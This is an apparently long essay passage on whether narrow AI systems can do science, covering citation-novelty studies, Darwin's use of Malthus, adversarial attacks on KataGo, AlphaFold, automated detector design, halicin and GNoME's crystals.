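Both sides argue from evolution. Ngo observed that it has done very little to optimise human brains for science, so people may be easy to overtake. A participant in the online discussion *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that machines easily beat people at chess because people are so badly adapted to many kinds of abstract thinking, and that machines much less driven by goals than people might also beat them at curing cancer for the same reason. Bensinger, by contrast, notes that evolution never selected anyone for skill at astrophysics, yet human brains can do astrophysics and all the other sciences too. He takes this as a sign that one general ability underlies them all.

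Both could be right. Human history shows that general ability is enough for science, but it can't show that general ability is necessary, because every scientist so far has had a human brain.

### Breadth among human scientists

If breadth helps people do better science, their publications should show some trace of it. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked for one in 17.9 million papers from all scientific fields. They examined which journals each paper cited together, and compared how often each pair of journals occurred with how often it would occur by chance:

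$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\sigma}$$

Here σ is the typical size of chance variation. A high z means that scientists cite the two journals together more often than chance would predict, and a negative z means that they do so less often. A paper's median z shows how conventional its journal pairings are overall, while its 10th-percentile z shows how unusual its least conventional pairings are.

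Most science is very conventional. *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, a 2017 chapter by Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues, reports z-scores for papers from the 1980s and 1990s, based on how often pairs of journals they cite appear together compared with chance. More than half of the papers had a median z above 64, and fewer than 4% had a median below zero. Only 41% had a 10th-percentile z below zero. But Uzzi and colleagues found that papers with highly conventional sources and a few unusual pairings were twice as likely to be among the most cited. Teams were 37.7% more likely than people working alone to add unusual combinations to familiar material.

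This pattern suggests that successful research usually combines depth in one field with a little material from elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the unusual material caused the success. Citations measure attention as well as quality, and a paper that draws on two fields has two groups of readers who might cite it.

The result about teams could favour narrow systems. If new combinations often arise when specialists from different fields work together, a group can supply breadth that its members lack. But these specialists are human and can explain their ideas to each other. We also can't tell from the study how much breadth would be best for a machine. Mukherjee and colleagues note that more than 1.4 million new indexed articles appear each year in 251 fields, which pushes people to specialise. Someone who reads widely has less time to read deeply. A language model can take in far more text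 than any person, so it may be able to cover many more fields than a human scientist can without losing depth.

Psychologists separately debate whether creativity is one general ability or many specific ones. In John Baer's studies, the people who wrote the most creative poems did not reliably write the most creative stories or make the most creative collages, which suggests that creativity is largely specific to the task. Jonathan Plucker has replied that the answer depends on how researchers measure creativity, since questionnaires about people's creative activities suggest it is more general. Robert Root-Bernstein and colleagues found that Nobel prizewinners in science were more likely than other scientists to have artistic hobbies, though the hobbies may reflect energy or curiosity rather than cause good science.

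If Baer is right, engineers wouldn't have to build a general faculty of creativity before building a system that does creative chemistry. But his studies don't show how well a system could do chemistry, or write poems, without the abilities all his participants shared, such as reading, planning and understanding what a story is. The studies compared people with one another, and an ability that everybody has can't explain the differences between them, however much the task depends on it.

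### Darwin and Malthus

Charles Darwin's use of an economist's idea is a well-known example of breadth in science. By 1838 he was convinced that species change, and he knew that breeders create new varieties by choosing which animals to mate. He didn't know what could do the choosing in nature. That autumn he read Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population*, for amusement according to his autobiography. Malthus argued that a human population doubles every 25 years if nothing checks it, while the food supply grows at best by equal amounts. If both start at 1, then after t years

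$$\text{population} = 2^{t/25}, \qquad \text{food} = 1 + \frac{t}{25}$$

After 200 years, the population would be 256 and the food supply only 9. Hunger, disease and other checks must therefore keep the population down. Darwin saw that the same holds for plants and animals. If far more young appear than can survive, those with useful variations will survive more often, and the species will change over many generations.

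A system that knew only natural history would have had most of the facts behind this argument and could in principle have put them together. Naturalists knew how many eggs a fish lays, and the botanist Augustin de Candolle and the geologist Charles Lyell had already written about a struggle for existence in nature. But Malthus had already worked out the reasoning, with numbers that showed how intense the pressure must be, and he applied it to members of a single species. Darwin wrote in his notebook that even de Candolle's forceful language did not convey the struggle as well as the inference from Malthus.

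The system would also have had no way to discover that an essay about human poverty was relevant to finches. A programmer could have added Malthus's principle to its data, but then the programmer would have made the connection between fields, which is the step Fodor thought so hard to explain.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently 20 years after Darwin read Malthus's essay, also credited Malthus. This makes it harder to dismiss Darwin's reading as a biographical accident. But both men were British naturalists at a time when Malthus was widely known, so it is not surprising that they both drew on him. Their success doesn't show that natural history alone could not have led to the same idea.

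## How far does an engine's skill reach beyond its own game?

AlphaGo can't apply its skill at Go to Tibetan Go, which differs from the standard game in only a few ways, including a bonus for occupying all four corners. Human Go players can usually adapt to these differences. Darwin connected much more distant subjects when he used an idea from economics to explain how species change.

### When the rules change

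AlphaGo's value network learned from games in which the corners carried no bonus. Programmers could add the bonus to the scoring of the quick games AlphaGo plays out during its search, but the value network supplies half of each evaluation and would still rate positions by the standard rules. Halina describes this as a limit of AlphaGo's "world model", its internal representation of how Go works. The program can plan flexibly within that model, but it has no information about which moves are good in any other game.

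AlphaGo would have a different problem in bangneki, a Korean variant of Go with a wager for every ten points of the losing margin. It ignores the margin, so it would give up a likely win by fifty points for a slightly likelier win by two, even though the larger win would earn five wagers and the smaller one almost nothing.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* proposes a similar test for video games. In the Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes. Someone who has learned to play can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to touch every floe exactly once. A network trained to get a high score would need new training for each of these goals, because its estimate of what each action is worth is based on the original goal.

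KataGo is more flexible, since one network handles many board sizes and rules. But its official networks start to play "nonsensically" on boards more than 30 lines wide, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. A copy that a volunteer spent months training on large boards beats the official networks there almost every time. KataGo's range therefore depends much more on practice than a skilled person's does.

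AlphaZero can't use what it learned in one game to play another. Its chess network has an output for each of 4,672 possible moves, while a Go network needs only 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing. Halina adds that applying a model of shogi to Go wouldn't work, because what is true of positions in one game isn't true in the other. People do carry some habits between games, such as checking the opponent's best reply. AlphaZero's tree search does this in chess, shogi and Go, but the search was written by programmers rather than learned.

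### How far the learning method reaches

The psychologist Gary Marcus makes a broader argument about what programmers supply. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes what any mind or machine can do as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here a, r and k stand for built-in algorithms, ways of representing things, and knowledge, and e stands for experience. DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero started as a blank slate, which would mean that r and k were zero and a was nearly zero. Marcus disagrees about all three. Besides the rules, AlphaGo Zero's programmers built in tree search and a type of network that recognises a pattern wherever it appears on the board. They also used the fact that a Go position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects the board. They removed this for AlphaZero because it would have been wrong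 for chess.

Marcus compares these programs with an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari games from the screen pixels, the score and the available joystick movements. That system had no built-in rules, tree search or knowledge of symmetry. Marcus suspects that it would have failed at Go, and concludes that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to its built-in structure. He expects that a system able to learn both kinds of game would need more built-in structure than either program had.

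MuZero's results later partly contradicted him. It kept the tree search but learned both Atari and board games without being given the rules. DreamerV3 (2023), by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, went further by learning more than 150 tasks with the same settings, from controlling simulated robots to collecting diamonds in the video game Minecraft. It learns a model of its environment and then trains on events that the model simulates.

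The methods have therefore become much more general. But the researchers still trained a separate copy of DreamerV3 for each task, and the copy that finds diamonds can't control a robot. Anyone applying such a method to chemistry could reuse the program, but would have to supply a new environment and reward and train it from scratch.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

Superhuman Go programs also fail in standard Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attacking program that beats KataGo even though amateurs can beat the attacker.

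The researchers trained the attacker in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They trained it only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its results improved.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones around the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo passed without capturing those stones, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules in use, the stray stones stopped KataGo from counting the area around them as territory. The attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all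 of the next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against this protected version and produced an attacker with a more serious trick. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99%. Often it detects the danger only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

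When KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker won 97% of 1,000 games. At ten million simulations per move, which take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

People can use the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

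Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. He avoided fights, built solid territory and won the deciding game by 11.5 points, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha). Against ordinary strong play, KataGo still has a large advantage over the best human.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. By the following May, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the latest network, even when KataGo ran only 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same network running 4,096 simulations per move.

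*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each defended program. The table gives the results when the defended program ran 65,536 simulations per move.

| Defence | How it works | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks (KataGo, May 2024) | Some training games start from positions that attackers have used | 56% |
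| Repeated attack and defence | Attacker and defender take turns training against each other for nine rounds | 42% |
| A vision transformer | A different type of network replaces KataGo's | 78% |

All three attackers used some form of ring. The rings varied in size and in the shape of the group inside, but a human player would find them about equally easy to handle.

The defences did help. KataGo's December 2023 network lost 65% of its games to one new attacker at 4,096 simulations per move, but only 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. After the nine rounds of training, a separately trained attacker won 81% of its games at 512 simulations and only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power. They think a Go program might become fully secure if researchers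 could find enough different attacks to train it on, but finding them takes a lot of computing power. In the nine rounds, the attacker's training used 18 times as much as the defender's.

The researchers tried the vision transformer because KataGo and similar programs all used convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe that might fail on large groups. In a ring-shaped group, for example, information passed from stone to stone could return to its starting point, and the network might count the same escape routes twice. A transformer can compare distant points directly, but it has the same weakness, even on an 11-by-11 board. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the cause is probably self-play training, or deep learning more generally.

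One attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where KataGo needed to capture a stone in return, but the rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier position. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, but its predictions in these positions are the same whether or not the rule applies. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 simulations per move, and more search prevented it more effectively than it prevented the ring attacks.

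Later designs look more promising. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. This reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24% in tests based on 24 of the original attacker's games. But the test used an old attacker, and all the defences in the table had also done well against old attackers. KataGo switched its main training run to transformers in August 2026. These networks are stronger and more efficient than its earlier ones, but the vision transformer's results suggest that the switch won't remove the weakness on its own.

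### Chess positions that beginners understand

Chess engines misjudge some blocked positions that people judge correctly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a post on LessWrong, gives an example in which White has extra pieces, including rooks, but no way to break through. Black can ignore the rooks and draw by moving the king back and forth. Even a beginner can see this, but Stockfish rates the position as winning for White.

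Stockfish eventually finds the draw through the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. At the start of the sequence, that point is too far ahead for its search to reach. Recent versions also lower their score gradually as moves pass without progress. This makes the score less wrong over time, but the adjustment doesn't depend on identifying why White can't win.

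The post does not say which version of Stockfish was used, and a commenter mentions recent progress on such positions, so the newest release may judge some of them correctly. The post reports that Leela Chess Zero does no better. But the chess transformer described earlier recognised a fortress, so engines differ in which blocked positions they misjudge.

The same commenter explains why the problem has lasted. Stockfish's developers accept a change only after testing it in a long series of games between versions of the engine. Fortresses are rare, and code to detect them has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. The commenter thinks it would be fairly easy to build a Stockfish that recognised fortresses but was slightly weaker overall. Stockfish has the weakness partly because its developers are trying to win as many games as possible, not to understand every position.

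### Missing concepts or rare positions?

These failures could mean that engines lack concepts that people have, or only that such positions were rare in the engines' training. Rarity is clearly part of the explanation. Rings seldom appear in self-play, because a program has little to gain from creating them against a copy of itself. KataGo quickly got better at handling particular rings once its training included them. People also make mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

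But rarity doesn't explain why KataGo kept losing to new kinds of ring after training on many others. A person who knows that a surrounded group dies if it can't be made safe can apply this to a ring of any size. Tseng and colleagues argue that KataGo never learned to represent rings as a general feature, even when they were decisive in its training. Similarly, practice on one Penrose position helped AlphaZero very little with another.

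The evidence from inside the network is mixed. The first group of researchers compared KataGo's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed or broke a ring. A few parts of the network responded very differently to the two positions, and training on rings changed those same parts. So KataGo does detect something about rings, but it seems to have only fragments of the concept, which work on familiar examples and don't extend reliably to new ones.

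An engine can be right about almost every position that comes up in ordinary play and still be confidently wrong about a simple position that doesn't. For science, this matters more than the number of games an engine loses, because a scientist exploring a new material or a new kind of molecule is often outside the range of familiar examples. In Go, an opponent can expose the error by capturing the stones, but checking a prediction about a new material or molecule may take months.

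### Chess players are narrow too

People's skills don't transfer well either, so people are less flexible than this comparison suggests. Many schools teach chess hoping it will improve children's performance in other subjects. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed 24 studies of this idea in 2016. On average, children who had chess lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on tests of mathematics, reading and general thinking than children who did not.

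However, hardly any of the studies gave the other children a new activity, so the chess groups might have improved because they had an enthusiastic teacher or enjoyed doing something different. Sala and Gobet therefore ran two experiments, published in 2017, in which some children learned chess, some learned another board game and the rest had only their normal lessons. The first experiment used draughts as the other game and involved 233 children aged about eight to ten. After the chess group had received 25 hours of teaching, the three groups did not differ significantly in mathematical problem-solving. The second experiment, which was much smaller and used Go instead of draughts, had a similar result.

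In another 2017 paper, *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet found that better-designed studies of music lessons and memory training also showed smaller benefits to unrelated abilities. Their explanation is that experts mostly learn a large number of patterns specific to their field. Chess masters, for example, remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but they lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random.

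These findings weaken the complaint that engines are narrow because what they learn in one game doesn't help them in another. Much of what human experts learn doesn't help them in other fields either. A brilliant chemist has no special skill at geology, and nobody thinks this makes the chemist less creative at chemistry.

But the children in these experiments could read, talk and do arithmetic before they learned chess. They used these general abilities to learn it, and they could go on to learn something else. AlphaZero has no such abilities, only its skill at chess. People are flexible mainly because the same person can learn many skills, and only to a small extent because one skill improves another. To compare a machine's flexibility with people's, researchers have to give it something new to learn and see how quickly it succeeds.

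### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of this kind. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. It consists of small games on a coloured grid, and nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The player has to try things out, notice what changes, guess the goal and make a plan. Later levels add new elements to those the player has already learned.

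The score depends on how efficiently the player learns. For a level that an AI system completes, it is roughly

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions a person needed}}{\text{actions the system needed}}\right)^2$$

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the system needs 100, the system scores 1% for that level. A low total can therefore mean that a system fails most levels, or that it completes them by long trial and error.

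The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that when the test came out, people could solve all its games and the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores shows how much the software around a model can affect the result.

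A chess rating measures how well a system plays, regardless of how much it trained. AlphaZero's rating would be the same whether it had needed 44 million practice games or 44. ARC-AGI-3 counts practice as part of the test. AlphaZero couldn't start an ARC-AGI-3 game, because it needs the rules before it can simulate anything. A method like MuZero or DreamerV3 could probably learn one of these games by playing it many times, but if it needed 1,000 times as many actions as a person, its score for a level would be 0.0001%. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would lose to Stockfish at chess, yet they can learn an unfamiliar game in close to the number of actions a person needs.

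The rise in scores from under 1% to 79% in eight months may partly reflect practice on similar games. Chollet's warning that developers can produce skill with enough training data applies to his own foundation's test too, although the games used for scoring are new to the models. The games are also much simpler than science. Each has a goal that its designers know the player can reach, and the player finds out immediately when a level is complete.

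## What have narrow systems discovered in science?

Some scientific problems, such as predicting a protein's shape, have a clear measure of success, as games do. Narrow systems have predicted protein shapes, designed physics experiments, found antibiotics and proposed new crystals. In each case, people first turned part of the problem into something a program could search or learn.

### The shapes of proteins

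A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. By 2021, biologists had found the shapes of around 100,000 proteins, out of billions of known sequences, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021).

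Researchers had long tried to calculate protein shapes from physics, but *Starting at Go* recounts that by about 2010 they were turning to statistical clues from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. A program can compare versions of a protein from many species, find the pairs of amino acids that vary together, and infer that the two in each pair are close together.

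AlphaFold's input is therefore the protein's own sequence together with the sequences of related proteins, and it can also use known structures of similar proteins. Its network keeps one table for the related sequences and another for every pair of amino acids in the protein, and repeatedly uses each table to update the other. It updates the pairs in groups of three, because the distances between any three points A, B and C must satisfy

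$$d_{AC} \le d_{AB} + d_{BC}$$

If A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. The last part of the network turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. AlphaFold then passes the result through the whole network several more times to refine it.

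Jumper and colleagues trained the network on structures that laboratories had already determined. They then had it predict about 350,000 more, kept the predictions with the highest confidence, and trained a new copy on those and the laboratory structures. As in self-play, the network learned partly from its own output, but there were no rules for checking that this output was correct.

AlphaFold's main test was CASP14, a competition held in 2020. The organisers gave each team the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories had recently determined but not yet published. One measure of error was

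$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x_i - y_i \rVert^2}$$

where x is the predicted position of an amino acid and y is its measured position, after lining up the two structures and leaving out the worst 5%. AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next best team's was 2.8. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, who helped to assess the competition, called the result astonishing. On a larger set of new structures outside the competition, AlphaFold's median error was 1.46 ångströms.

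In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) used AlphaFold to predict the structures of nearly all human proteins. Laboratory structures had covered only 17% of the amino acids in those proteins. A public database now has predictions for almost every known protein, and biologists who don't specialise in structure use them routinely, according to *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold*. Some use them to generate hypotheses. In 2024, for example, a team in Vienna looked for proteins that help sperm attach to eggs. The biologists chose the question and the candidates, and a version of AlphaFold predicted that a little-studied protein, Tmem81, joins two others on the sperm's surface. Experiments supported the prediction.

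AlphaFold predicts a protein's final structure, but not how the protein folds into it. The network's intermediate steps are not a model of folding, because they often break the protein chain, which stays connected when a real protein folds. A correct prediction also doesn't explain how long folding takes or why some proteins misfold and cause disease. The network may have learned something about the forces involved, since it correctly arranged the amino acids around a zinc ion that it doesn't represent. But it could also have learned this arrangement as a pattern, because many known structures contain zinc.

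### Physics experiments designed by computer

Mario Krenn began automating the design of experiments as a doctoral student in Vienna. He wanted to put several photons into complicated entangled states, in which measurements on the photons are linked in ways that can't be explained by describing each photon separately. He and his colleagues couldn't work out how to produce some of these states, so he wrote a program called Melvin. It combined standard optical parts at random, calculated the state each arrangement would produce, and kept the arrangements that matched the target. Melvin found designs the physicists had missed, and laboratories later built some of them.

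Krenn, Drori and Adhikari applied the idea to much larger machines in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; journal version 2025). The LIGO observatories in the United States detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time, by sending laser light down two perpendicular 4-kilometre arms and recombining it. A passing wave stretches one arm and shortens the other, which changes the recombined light.

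Ten mirrors and beam splitters alone allow more than 100 million different layouts. The physicists avoided searching these one by one by designing a large grid of optical parts with adjustable settings. A mirror that lets all the light through is effectively absent, so a program can change the layout by gradually changing the settings. Their search program, Urania, started from thousands of random settings and improved many of them in parallel. An existing simulator calculated how sensitive each design would be. In simplified form, Urania tried to minimise

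$$\text{cost} = \int_{f_0}^{f_1} \log S(f)\,df + \alpha P_{\text{optics}} + \beta P_{\text{detector}}$$

S(f) is the noise relative to the signal at frequency f, and f₀ and f₁ are the limits of the range the physicists cared about. The two P terms are penalties for sending too much light through the optics or into the detector, and α and β set their weights. The simulator checked 100 frequencies in the range. When it checked fewer, Urania found useless designs that were very sensitive only at those frequencies.

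Urania is closer to Deep Blue than to AlphaGo because it searches widely and evaluates designs using known physics, rather than learning from examples. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, it had found more than 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a proposed next-generation detector, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager's settings for the same frequencies. One design, for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge, was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 (4.1³) times the volume of space, so it could observe about 69 times as many of these events.

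These gains come from simulation, and the main search left out some sources of noise. When the physicists simplified three designs to study them, they found that heat in the mirror coatings would cause unacceptable noise. They reran the optimisation with a longer minimum distance between mirrors, which reduced this noise, but the broadband design would still need better coatings to achieve its full benefit.

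The physicists also learned new techniques from the designs. Most of those they examined send laser light into the far ends of the two arms, whereas LIGO sends it in through a beam splitter where the arms meet. The new arrangement responds to gravitational waves in the same way but can use weaker lasers and has one less thing to control. Another design, for detecting supernovae, uses the pressure of light on 10-gram mirrors to amplify the signal about a thousandfold while adding much less noise. Physicists already knew a version of this effect, the "optical spring", and Krenn and colleagues describe the design as a new generalisation of it.

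### Screening for antibiotics

In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues at MIT and other institutions reported an antibiotic they named halicin. They first tested about 2,300 molecules on the bacterium *E. coli* and found that 120 stopped it growing. They used the results to train a neural network to estimate, from a molecule's structure, the probability that it will stop *E. coli* growing.

The network then scored a library of existing drugs and drug candidates, which *Machine Learning in Antibacterial Drug Design* puts at 6,111 molecules. The researchers tested the 99 with the highest scores, and 51 worked. They also tested the 63 with the lowest scores, and only two worked, so the scores clearly helped predict which molecules would work. People then looked among the successful molecules for one with low predicted toxicity and a structure unlike known antibiotics. They chose halicin, which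 chemists had previously studied as a possible diabetes treatment.

Later searches used the same general method, but the most recent one generated its own candidates.

| Search | Candidates scored | Tested in the laboratory | Active against the target bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halicin study, existing drugs (2020) | 6,111 | 99 | 51 |
| Halicin study, chemical catalogue (2020) | 107 million | 23 | 8 |
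| Abaucin, existing drugs (2023) | 6,680 | 240 | 9 |
| Newly generated molecules (2025) | over 36 million | 24 | 7 |

The network's score only predicts whether a molecule will stop bacteria from growing, so biologists had to find out how halicin does this. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* explains that halicin disrupts the difference in acidity that bacteria maintain across their inner membrane to store energy. The biologists also tested halicin in infected mice, where it worked against two dangerous species, according to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*.

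*In Vivo Effect of Halicin on Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus-Infected Caenorhabditis elegans* notes that halicin performed poorly against drug-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a common cause of hospital infections. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* adds that halicin's structure is partly familiar, since two older antibiotics also have a nitro group attached to a five-membered ring. A February 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics*, still describes halicin as a candidate, and results in mice are much weaker evidence than results in patients.

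The 2025 study, by Aarti Krishnan and colleagues at MIT, weakens the objection that these systems only pick from lists. Its programs designed new molecules from fragments or from scratch, and two of the molecules cleared infections in mice well enough to justify further work. But chemists had to decide which of the 36 million designs they could make, and they made only 24.

### GNoME's crystals

In November 2023 DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had discovered 2.2 million new crystals. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, trained neural networks on about 69,000 known and calculated materials to predict a crystal's energy. They produced candidates mainly by replacing some of the elements in existing crystals with others, which gave more than a billion possibilities. They used the networks to pick out the promising ones, then checked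 those with density functional theory (DFT), a slower quantum-mechanical calculation. They added the results to the training data and repeated the process.

GNoME used a neural network to select candidate crystal structures, checked them with density functional theory (DFT) calculations, and trained the network on the results before the next round. Over six rounds, the share of selected structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way, using a slow search to correct a fast network that then guided the next search.

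A crystal counts as stable if its atoms couldn't reach a lower energy by rearranging into a mixture of other compounds. In symbols, the crystal's energy relative to its best competitor is

$$\Delta E = E_{\text{crystal}} - \min E_{\text{mixture}}$$

and the crystal is stable if this is zero or less. GNoME's 2.2 million crystals passed the test against previously known materials. They also compete with one another, however, and only 381,000 were still stable after the researchers included all of them. Future discoveries could displace some of these too, just as GNoME's displaced at least 5,000 older entries. As evidence that the predictions are realistic, Merchant and colleagues report that other scientists had independently made 736 of the crystals.

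Two materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), then examined samples of the results. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, they wrote that they had not yet found any strikingly novel compounds, though they expected that some existed. They picked ten of the stable crystals at random, and each had essentially the same structure as a known crystal. More than 18,000 entries contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in tiny amounts.

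Their most important criticism concerns the scorer. One of GNoME's crystals contains terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen, with terbium and samarium each in their own fixed positions. The two metals are so alike that in a real crystal they would almost certainly mix at random, which would make it a variant of a known structure. DFT misses this because it calculates energy at absolute zero. At higher temperatures, stability depends on the free energy,

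$$F = E - TS$$

where T is temperature and S is entropy, which is higher when atoms mix. At 1,000 kelvin, perfectly random mixing of the two metals would lower F by about 0.024 electronvolts per atom. The final GNoME networks predict DFT energies to within about 0.011 electronvolts per atom, so the missing term is about twice as large as their typical error. Even a perfect imitation of DFT would have the same fault.

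In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Google DeepMind said that it stood by all the paper's claims, that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that reusing known structures with different elements was part of the design. That is a fair reply to part of the criticism, since a familiar structure with new elements can have new properties. Cheetham and Seshadri also accept that the overall compositions are credible. But DeepMind's reply doesn't address disorder, and the chemist Robert Palgrave told 404 Media that some predictions, such as H₂O₁₁, were clearly nonsensical.

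Later work has mostly strengthened the critics' case. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported in 2023 that it had made 43 new compounds, but Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues concluded that none of them was new. In *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* (2025), Widdowson and Kurlin found near-duplicates of all 43 in existing databases. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) argues that this is a general problem, because databases that omit disordered crystals make ordered versions of them look new. Two years after GNoME's announcement, the news article *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases* reported that Kurlin's group had found 1,224 pairs of exact duplicates in GNoME's results, and that some critics wanted the journal to retract the paper.

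Some researchers also doubt that the crystals are useful. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 that might conduct lithium ions well enough for batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri reply that the proposed compositions contain elements that usually make such materials break down in a working battery. Schoop told 404 Media that scientists know the properties of only a fraction of the roughly 50,000 inorganic crystals already on record, so she doubts that they need millions more.

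Another narrow system may help with the disorder problem. Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, developed machine-learning tools that flag crystals likely to be disordered, so that researchers can check them with more suitable calculations. But chemists first had to notice what the original score left out. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue more generally that AI will produce real materials only when combined with deep chemical insight.

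### Did each success need an automatic scorer?

Krenn and colleagues name three conditions for this kind of discovery: an enormous search space, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. Chess and Go meet all three, and so does the design of gravitational-wave detectors.

The other cases fit this pattern less closely. AlphaFold doesn't generate many structures and choose the best, and it predicts without a simulator. A program scored its predictions automatically only during training, by comparing them with known structures. The antibiotic researchers had no simulator of a living bacterium either, so they trained a network on laboratory results and used its predictions as scores. Data from slow experiments can take the place of a simulator once people have collected it.

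Every success depended on people deciding in advance what the system should predict or optimise. A reliable result also required either a score that matched what scientists cared about or an independent test that could reveal a mismatch. CASP14 provided such a test for AlphaFold, and lab tests on bacteria did so for halicin. The predictions of GNoME's networks closely matched their scorer, but the scorer left out disorder, and searching more candidates couldn't correct that.

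The best candidates for an exception are cases where scientists got a new concept from a system's output. One of Melvin's designs puzzled Krenn because it produced entanglement in a way he didn't recognise. He eventually saw that it overlapped the paths of photons from different crystals, so that nobody could tell which crystal a photon had come from. A 1991 experiment had used a similar trick for another purpose. Krenn and colleagues developed the idea into a general method, "entanglement by path identity", which physicists can apply without the program.

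In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with mathematicians who study knots, or closed loops in space. They trained a small network to predict a property of each knot called its signature from measurements of the geometry around the knot. Mathematicians had no theory connecting the two, but the network predicted the signature far better than chance. The researchers then found that it relied mainly on three of the measurements. From these, Marc Lackenby and András Juhász defined a new quantity, the "natural slope". Their first conjecture about it was false, but they revised it and proved a theorem that links the slope to the signature.

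These systems still worked on problems with automatic scorers. Melvin had a target state, and the knot network had correct signatures to learn from. Neither score measured whether an idea was new or interesting. The physicists and mathematicians saw value in the output that the scores didn't capture, and they formed the concepts, much as Go players changed their theory of the game after studying AlphaGo's moves. A narrow system can therefore help people form a new concept without being able to form one itself.

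### Who made the discovery?

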